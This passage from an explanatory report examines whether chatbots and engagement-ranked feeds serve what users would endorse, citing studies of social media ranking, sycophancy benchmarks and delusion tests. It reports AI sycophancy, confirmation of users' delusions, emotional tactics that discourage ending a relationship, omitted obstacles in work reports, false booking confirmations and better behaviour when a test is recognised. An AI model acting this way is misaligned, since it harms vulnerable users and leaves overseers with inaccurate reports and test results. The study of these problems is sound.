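Such grief shows that people wanted what they had lost, but not whether they would endorse the attachment on reflection. People grieve for partners who treated them badly as well as for loving ones, and people who quit smoking may miss cigarettes terribly. Grief isn't evidence that an attachment was unhealthy either, so the woman who lost her AI husband may have lost something that made her life better.

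Protest is also hard to interpret. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If so, people would protest whether or not the model had been good for them. Many of the posts Lai studied also complained that OpenAI had taken away users' choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote. A person can object to losing that choice without having decided that the attachment is good for them.

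The reasons people gave are more informative than their distress. Others can check a claim that GPT-4o helped someone through an illness or got them talking to friends again. It would also help to ask the same people a year later whether they wished they still had GPT-4o or were glad to be without it. Their answers would not be decisive, since people adapt to losses, but they would no longer be under the model's daily influence.

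### Judging a system that shapes its judges

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) explains why this problem goes beyond GPT-4o. It begins with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot character. The blogger enjoyed talking to it more than to 99% of people, but later described being "emotionally hijacked". This is only one person's account, but it resembles wireheading in that the blogger enjoyed the experience without endorsing it.

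Developers usually align an AI by specifying what people want, then using people's feedback to check whether the AI provides it. Both steps assume that people's wants and judgments are independent of the AI. But in a long relationship, the AI influences both what its user wants and how the user judges its behavior. "Socioaffective alignment" means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other.

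Approval alone cannot show which chatbot is better for people, because using a chatbot may change which kind they prefer. Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split between wanting a chatbot that acts like a friend and wanting one that keeps its distance. A company gives them all the friendly one, and after six months 700 prefer it. If the company had given them the distant one, 700 might have come to prefer that. The company could truthfully report 70% approval in either case, so it could not use that figure to decide which chatbot to build.

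The later trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that this can happen. People who talked to relationship-seeking versions became more interested in AI companionship than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones, who grew to like the cooler style. Because people were assigned to versions at random, the version they got partly shaped what they came to want.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues use the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Neither the AI nor the company has to intend it. They count emotional tactics that keep people from ending the relationship as social reward hacking, and relate these tactics to corrigibility, the AI safety principle that people should be able to change a system or shut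 it down without resistance. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, the resistance came from users rather than the model, and OpenAI brought it back.

An obvious objection is that friends, teachers and spouses also change what we want, and we don't usually dismiss a happy marriage because it shaped the couple's tastes. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues accept that influence can be legitimate, and admit that it is hard to tell legitimate changes in preference from undue influence. Their argument is compatible with considering what attached users say, but it also requires some evidence independent of the relationship.

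They suggest looking at the basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Each can conflict with what a user wants from a chatbot in the moment. Instant help may please people but leave them less capable, advice from a trusted companion may replace their own judgment, and an undemanding companion may make human relationships seem like too much trouble. A good companion could also serve these needs, for instance by helping a shy person practice a difficult conversation.

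Zhao and colleagues measured such needs in their trial. Two weeks after the break from AI ended, people who had taken the longer break reported feeling more competent and more autonomous than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations each. These differences had not been significant when the break ended, so another trial needs to confirm them. They also mostly concern practical use of ChatGPT. Nobody has yet run such a trial with people who are deeply attached to a companion chatbot, and taking the companion away would risk the kind of grief that followed the loss of GPT-4o.

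## Do engagement-ranked feeds give people what they say they want?

Researchers can rearrange a person's social media feed, often without the person noticing, so they have been able to run large experiments on what happens when a system optimizes for engagement. Similar experiments on companion chatbots are harder to run, because researchers can hardly take a chatbot away from someone who is attached to it.

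### How a feed ranks posts

A feed's recommender scores a post by multiplying the predicted probability of each kind of reaction by a weight and adding up the results. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

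In the first set of ranking weights that Twitter published, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to was worth 75, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon revised the file containing them, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which also found that negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested in this tweet", had a high weight.

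X published the code of a newer system in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. A model adapted from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, now predicts users' reactions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement.

Such a formula can rank a post that a user doesn't value above one that she does. In an invented example, one post is a friend's advice on repairing a leaking roof, which the user would be glad to have seen. The other insults people who vote as she does, and she may well reply to it even though she would rather not have seen it.

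| Predicted reaction | Weight | Roof advice | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 2% |
| Reply | 27 | 1% | 5% |
| Click on "not interested" | −100 | 0% | 0.5% |
| Total score | | 0.47 | 0.87 |

The insult ranks first because the formula gives an angry reply the same weight as a grateful one. If the chance that she would click "not interested" were 1% instead of 0.5%, the insult's score would fall to 0.37 and the advice would rank first. The formula can therefore account for disapproval only if people express it by pressing a button. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely get this kind of feedback about what users want, so engagement remains the main target.

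### Choosing what is tempting

Economists and psychologists have long studied why people choose things they don't value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, apply this work to recommenders by giving every item two properties. Enrichment is the value that the user really wants from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

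choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much enrichment counts when the user chooses. The user's options include anything they could do outside the platform. The following example uses invented scores and a λ of 0.25, a typical value in the researchers' simulations.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
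| Popular science show | 5 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Cat video | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Online gambling, outside the platform | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user goes off to gamble and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the science show, the user watches it and gets 5. If it recommends both the science show and the cat video, the user picks the cat video and gets 2. An extra option could not hurt a person who always chose what was best for them.

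A platform that knew exactly what people valued would still have to consider what tempts them. In a simulation with 1,000 users, Anwar and colleagues found that recommending the most enriching items did worse than recommending items based on clicks when the alternatives outside the platform were tempting and of little value. Their own method, which accounts for both value and temptation, did best in every scenario they report. This is unsurprising, since the simulated users behaved according to the model behind the method.

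Clicks alone don't show how enriching an item is. A concert film with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 4 has a choice score of 5, the same as the cat video, so the user is equally likely to click on either. Ratings can distinguish them if people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose it, as Anwar and colleagues assume. With a weight of 0.75 on enrichment, the film's rating score would be 7 and the cat video's 3. This is why the method needs explicit feedback. The same ambiguity between values and irrationalities arose in Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender.

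Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that the model fits services such as YouTube and Netflix better than it fits X or Facebook. People decide whether to start a film, but they have usually read a short post before they can decide whether to read it.

### Staying for one more post

For feeds of short posts, it is more useful to ask when people stop scrolling. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, even though the guest is hoping someone will move the bowl.

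In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each post has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and the user then goes on to the next post automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. This gives

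expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the posts the reflective self wants to see, and the second covers those the user scrolls through after having had enough. If the expected net value is negative, the user does not open the app.

In an invented example, v is 1.5 and W is 1. The company can change the feed by making posts more worthwhile or harder to stop scrolling through.

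| Feed | p | q | Posts per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen sessions from 10 posts to 14. A company that measures only session length would consider them equally good, although one leaves the user better off than before and the other much worse off. If the company keeps making the feed harder to stop using, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

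The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not help. The company fails because it treats what users do as evidence of what they want. Banning posts that people find hard to resist would not solve the problem either, because such posts can also be worth more to them. If posts hooked the user half the time but were worth 1.7 each, a session would last 11 posts and have a net value of 6, more than with the original feed.

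Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is close to endorsement. They also assume that this self decides whether to open the app and can predict how the visit will go. If so, return visits would be a better sign of value than session length. But people also open apps out of habit, and return visits were also higher for OpenAI's sycophantic HH model.

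### Twitter in February 2023

The models show that engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. Milli and colleagues measured this on Twitter in February 2023. They had 806 users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown them. For comparison, the team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

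The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets that the ranking selected also expressed more hostility towards the other side (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

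The last row shows mixed results on what people say they want. Overall, they slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets, and they felt a little happier (+0.12) as well as angrier. But they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. In Twitter's own tests, the engagement ranking had made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent did not reveal that they wanted these political tweets less.

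Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, and its tweets had made readers happier. It was also less hostile, but almost entirely because it removed attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People may endorse a feed that is bad for their relations with others. However, the pool was small and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

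The audit covered a single point in time, and X has since replaced the ranking system used then. Participants had to judge every tweet, which people don't normally do while scrolling. They were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

### What later studies of X found

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the mismatch continued after Twitter became X. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users and asked them about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. A language model identified which values each post expressed. The accounts that users followed tended to post in line with the users' values (average correlation of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). But among those accounts' posts, the ranking tended to favor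 ones that expressed values the users cared less about (−0.15).

The mismatch was much stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Epstein and colleagues point out that Twitter's published formula had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If people reply in order to object, the recommender learns to show them more to object to. This is the mechanism in the example of the insult and the roof advice, but it is still only a hypothesis, because the analysis of individual engagement covers just 149 people and doesn't test causation. Someone who cares most about tradition may also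 want to read about other things, so people wouldn't necessarily reject a feed that departs from their values.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. They tested how people are affected by posts that express hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, some participants saw far fewer of these posts, while others saw more. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

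People rated how they felt on scales from 0 to 100 in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 when the feed showed fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when it showed more. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

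Removing most of the hostile posts did not significantly reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Most of the differences were toward lower engagement, so a small loss is still possible. But hostile posts did not attract more engagement than milder political ones, so X may be making people angry for very little gain in use.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's whole ranking instead of one kind of post. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more (0.14 standard deviations) and shifted to the right on current political issues. Their well-being and their hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

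People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had already led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following. A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what people would have chosen without the algorithm. The Twitter audit may understate the ranking's long-term influence for the same reason, since its comparison feed came from accounts that the ranking may have helped people find.

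### Five alternatives to engagement ranking

If engagement ranking harms people, a better ranking should leave them better off. The largest test of this idea is Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their usual feeds or to get one of five alternatives. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X while they used a computer, over six months around the 2024 presidential election. The five rankings worked as follows:

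- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced some political posts with ones that contradict common ideas about Democrats and Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to find valuable.
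- *Add News* inserted articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The average gap in the United States has taken about two and a half years to grow by that much.

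Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as learning something useful or seeing something that affected them badly, worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. General well-being did not change detectably.

These results complicate the case against engagement ranking. Use of X rose when its ranking was replaced, which should not happen if that ranking was already the best possible one for holding people's attention. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, says the team doesn't know why the platforms differed. X may have aimed for engagement without achieving as much of it as it could. In that case, a company could drop some of the content that people object to without losing use, and the objective alone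 would not explain its failure to do so.

A ranking that researchers considered better for society did not feel better to users. The drop in reported experience came mainly from *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which both inserted posts from accounts that people didn't follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have displaced others that people found valuable. They add in their summary that they had little chance to test the rankings with users beforehand, and that more news about the other side may be depressing. The ranking that moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience.

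But four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarization, and the fifth aimed to inform. None aimed to show people what they say they want, so the experiment doesn't show that a feed built to do so would fail to please them. The experiment also didn't change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, and fewer than half of the participants completed the final survey. A real benefit to well-being might therefore have been too small to detect.

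The lack of an effect on well-being also doesn't show that social media is harmless, because all five rankings kept people on the same platforms and left much of the content in place. If the harm comes from the hours people spend there, or from comparing themselves with others, reordering posts would do little to reduce it.

### Limits, regret and collective traps

Studies of whether people want to use these platforms less can detect harms unrelated to the order of posts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier. Anwar and colleagues cite research on YouTube users who felt "sucked down a rabbit hole" and spent a long time watching videos they considered mediocre. They also describe a study of an online DVD rental service in which the films people put on their lists differed from the ones they later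 watched.

Regret could be a passing mood, so it helps to see whether people will restrict themselves in advance. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). Some participants got an app that let them limit their future screen time. They set limits without being paid to, and their social media use fell substantially. People with no self-control problem would have had no reason to restrict themselves.

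In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to cut down for a few weeks. Participants kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that their earlier use was partly habit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on their economic model, but the limits themselves are good evidence of what people endorse. Most participants used them to cut back rather than quit, which implies that people also endorse much of their use.

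People can also use a platform willingly and still wish that it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students kept their accounts. But the average user would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram.

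A company looking at the first pair of figures would conclude that its users value the product highly. The second pair suggests that much of this value lies in not being left out. A student who joins TikTok because all her friends are on it may be making the best choice open to her, which differs from a failure of self-control. She endorses the choice but not the situation that forces it on her. This trap could also exist with a chronological feed, so the result is evidence against the platforms as a whole, not against engagement ranking in particular.

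### Unendorsed, but not especially pleasant

Feeds clearly meet the first condition for wireheading users, because they optimize for signals users give off. The evidence on whether users endorse what they get is also stronger for feeds than for most chatbots. People set limits on their own use, and on Twitter they said they wanted fewer of the political posts that the ranking showed them.

Feeds fit the condition that the state is pleasant much less well. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the extra scrolling only wastes the reflective self's time. Such a user resembles the rat at the lever. Feeds also entertain people, as the small rise in happiness on Twitter indicates, and someone who enjoys an hour of videos and then regrets it would be closer to the bliss loop. But the experiments on X cannot show how common this is, because they did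 not ask people to judge the same posts both while enjoying them and later.

Session length alone doesn't show whether a user disapproves of a post, but other data can. Twitter's published formula included a prediction of whether the user would reject a post, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's more recent code, lists mutes and blocks among the signals that can count against one. The recommender therefore has an estimate of one kind of disapproval, but it will still show the post first if the expected replies outweigh that estimate.

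## Can an AI's knowledge of its users' values be made to govern what it does?

When a recommender predicts that a user will reject a post but shows it anyway, its operator could give that prediction more weight in the ranking. Chatbot developers can go further, because a language model can judge whether a whole reply flatters the user, and training can reward replies that it judges free of flattery. Developers can then test how much the training objective explains the gap between what a model can recognize and what it does. If flattery becomes rarer once the model's judgment counts towards the reward, the earlier objective was a large part of the problem. If flattery stays as common, the judging model may not detect it, or other rewards may outweigh this one.

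### Grading replies against a text

Anthropic introduced the best-known method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model first answers a prompt, critiques its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The trained model then produces pairs of answers to further prompts, and a language model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers train a preference model on these picks and use its predictions as the reward, as in RLHF. In the original experiments, the AI's picks replaced people's judgments of which answer was less harmful, but people still judged which was more helpful.

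OpenAI described another method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. Developers give a model the relevant rules alongside a prompt, and the model reasons about how they apply before it answers. A second model grades the results against the rules. Developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train on the best examples, so that the model learns to recall the rules when they are not in the prompt. Next, they apply reinforcement learning, using the second model's grades as a reward signal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, the company now teaches its models the Model Spec through many worked examples. It also trains them to respond appropriately when someone shows signs of a mental health problem.

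Both methods resemble Matthew Barnett's idea that developers could use a model's judgments to tell good outcomes from bad. Rob Bensinger's worry about imperfect criteria also applies, because people write the rules and decide how much the grades count.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate a flattering reply 2 points above a candid one, and that a reply loses 3 points whenever the grader detects flattery. If the grader detects crude flattery 90% of the time, crude flattery loses 2.7 points on average and scores below the candid reply. If it detects subtle flattery only 20% of the time, subtle flattery loses 0.6 points on average and still scores above the candid reply. Training would then replace crude flattery with subtle flattery. A penalty of 11 points would make the candid reply score highest in both cases, but it would also heavily penalize deserved praise that the grader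 misclassified as flattery.

Written criteria can have hidden biases. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, awards points for meeting written criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI therefore deducts points for length, which lowered GPT-5.5's score on the version for clinicians from 57.2 to 51.8. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that criteria built on a value such as social harmony can introduce a bias towards agreement. This is harder to correct than a bias towards length, which is easy to measure.

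### Rules on flattery, engagement and reliance

In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to change the facts in an answer based on how a user phrases the question, and to act as a firm sounding board instead of giving praise when asked for criticism. In October 2025 the company added a section on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages behavior that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. Under the GPT-6 Astra card, a model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With teenagers, it should also avoid romantic role-play and never present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

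Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to the idea of endorsement. Anthropic asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and to avoid fostering engagement or reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

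This instruction takes the fourth condition for wireheading users and turns it, almost unchanged, into a rule. To follow it, Claude has to guess what a person would endorse, often from a single conversation. That is easy when the person has stated a goal, but hard when they are lonely, enjoy the company and have never asked themselves whether it is good for them.

OpenAI settles some of these questions by defining unhealthy attachment. Clinicians helped the company write the definition, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI's test of emotional reliance then checks whether a model's replies break the resulting policy. A good score means the model follows the company's definition, but it doesn't show that fewer users become dependent.

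The rules also cover the model's conduct and leave the company free to choose its business targets. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released a GPT-4o update that flattered users in April 2025. A rule changes a model only if it affects the model's training or the decision to release it.

### Changes from one model to the next

After that episode OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic. It scored replies in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI reported that, on a fixed set of messages likely to draw flattery, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% with GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons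 before answering. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's behavior changes when its developer rewards what a judge can recognize. However, GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that reward. OpenAI also acknowledged that less sycophancy sometimes meant less satisfied users. One would expect that drop if training on user approval had rewarded flattery, and it gives a company a reason to stop reducing flattery before it is gone.

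Two months later, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that replies to people in distress fell short of the desired behavior 65 to 80% less often.

Later results show that such gains can shrink. OpenAI now tests its models in long simulated conversations with difficult users and counts the replies that break its policies. The table converts the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) into the percentage of replies that violated a policy.

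| Model in ChatGPT | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.6 | 1.3 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.4 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 9.9 |

Between June and August, the failure rate roughly tripled for both emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI considers only the self-harm increase statistically significant, and it saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the new model with live users. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. These changes suggest that each new model has to learn the rules again and may learn them less well than the previous one did.

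Anthropic has reported large gains too. In one test, newer Claude models took over conversations in which users had described mental health struggles or thoughts of self-harm and older models had sometimes responded badly. A model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.5 91%. This test measures crisis handling more than flattery. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage, dismiss or moralize too much. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the model more negative in general rather than better at judging when praise is deserved.

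The published evidence on the newest models is less specific. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports on its work (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A report that omits an obstacle can please a user for the same reason as the false booking confirmations Williams and colleagues' model learned to give. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz found "noticeable slippage" in Claude Fable 5.2 on some measures of harmlessness, but suspected that the model was often right and the grading criteria wrong.

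No published test appears to measure sycophancy in GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 on the same scale. The companies use different prompts, graders and definitions, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores even between its own system cards. Readers can use the figures to compare models given the same test, but not to tell which company's chatbot flatters least.

Even comparisons between models on the same test can mislead, because OpenAI builds many of its tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a tenth of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up of prompts the old model failed, the old model will fail every time and the new one only about a tenth of the time, so the new model will look ten times better even though the two are equally good.

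A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested 8.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use internally, although this has so far had only modest effects on its behavior. A model that flatters less only when it suspects a test would have learned the rule against flattery without following it with real users. Measurements on real traffic, like OpenAI's for GPT-5, are therefore better evidence than scores on fixed prompts.

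### How models respond to delusional users

Independent tests avoid some of these problems by giving the same conversations to models from several companies. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 conversations written by a clinician, each with twelve user messages. The user starts lonely, curious or anxious, develops a delusion, such as having a messianic mission or a romance with the AI, and finally proposes to act on it. The user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in half of the conversations and hides them behind reasonable-sounding requests in the other half.

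An AI judge scored each reply. Replies to delusions scored 0 if the model challenged the belief, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it agreed or elaborated. Replies to harmful requests scored 0 for refusal and 2 for full compliance. The judge also counted how many of the last six replies included advice to seek help.

| Model | Confirms delusion (0–2) | Enables harm (0–2) | Suggests help (out of 6) |
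|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

With only 16 conversations per model, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on delusions could be chance, but the gap between either of them and the Gemini models is too large to be chance. All of these models could probably have explained why nobody should encourage a delusion, but they differed in whether they acted on that knowledge.

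The pattern suggests that training choices matter more than ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Flash but did only slightly better. GPT-5 confirmed delusions far less than GPT-4o, which is consistent with OpenAI's own figures, although the tests measure different things. Au Yeung and colleagues likewise found no clear sign that larger models are safer. The test can't identify which choices mattered, because the companies differ in data, rules and reward signals all at once.

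Overall, the models did worse when the user hid the delusion. A rule about delusions is hardest to apply in these cases, because the model must first notice that an ordinary-sounding request is part of a dangerous plan. The conversations are also scripted, so the user continues the same way even after a reply that might have calmed a real person. The models are more than a year old. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots as the public uses them, notes that it is still unclear how they behave across hundreds of millions of people.

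If training choices matter this much, developers need ways to measure which ones are good. Researchers have decent measures of agreement with false claims, but much weaker ones of unearned praise and of reliance that a user would not endorse. A developer that optimized a poor measure would have the same problem as one that optimizes thumbs-up ratings.

### Who decides what well-being is

A chatbot could stop flattering its users and still do them little good. In *Position* (2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode that optimizes for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Training would reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users would also choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach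 that challenges them. The chatbot would have to justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

An advantage of opting in is that people who choose a coach before they need one say what they want while nobody is flattering them, much like people who set a limit on their screen time. But those most at risk may never opt in. A user who believes a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy to them has little reason to switch to a more skeptical mode, and could overrule that mode even if they did.

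Training on later outcomes is also technically hard. Suppose someone receives 2,000 replies in a month and then reports feeling slightly better. The report doesn't show which replies helped, or whether the improvement came from something else, such as a new job. Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and argue that training tends to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Kirk and colleagues needed about 2,000 people and four weeks to estimate how relationship-seeking chatbots affect emotional health, whereas RLHF uses thousands of comparisons between replies.

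A developer could train a model to predict the later outcome from a single conversation, and reward the chatbot according to that prediction instead. But the chatbot could learn to raise the predicted score without helping anyone, just as Meta's chatbot learned to get hearts by saying goodbye at the wrong moments, and the developer would not find out for months.

The deeper difficulty is choosing which outcome to reward. Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, as how well a person functions and how their life goes over time, without committing to one philosophical theory. Training, however, requires a numerical measure. If a nurse asks whether to leave a secure job to paint, a chatbot rewarded for users' low stress after six months may advise her to stay, while one rewarded for their sense of purpose after ten years may advise her to go. The advice could change again if the reward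 included her family's interests. Even complete knowledge of the nurse would not determine which of these the developer should reward.

A reward for low regret would count some harmed users as successes, though it looks like a safer target because the person judges for herself. Sharma and colleagues found users who had lost money or relationships because of false beliefs and who thanked Claude for confirming those beliefs. The reward could even favor a chatbot that is good at persuading people that things turned out well, which is the "satisfaction centers" problem that Robin Lee Powell raised against Hibbard.

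Paternalism is the opposite risk. A chatbot trained to correct unhealthy beliefs may treat a novelist, or someone with an odd but harmless theory, as if they needed treatment. If it learns to guide people towards its own view without admitting that it disagrees with them, it will be manipulating them, even if its view is good. Anderson and colleagues' requirement that a chatbot explain its objections helps, because users can reject an objection that is stated openly.

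### Counting a person's options

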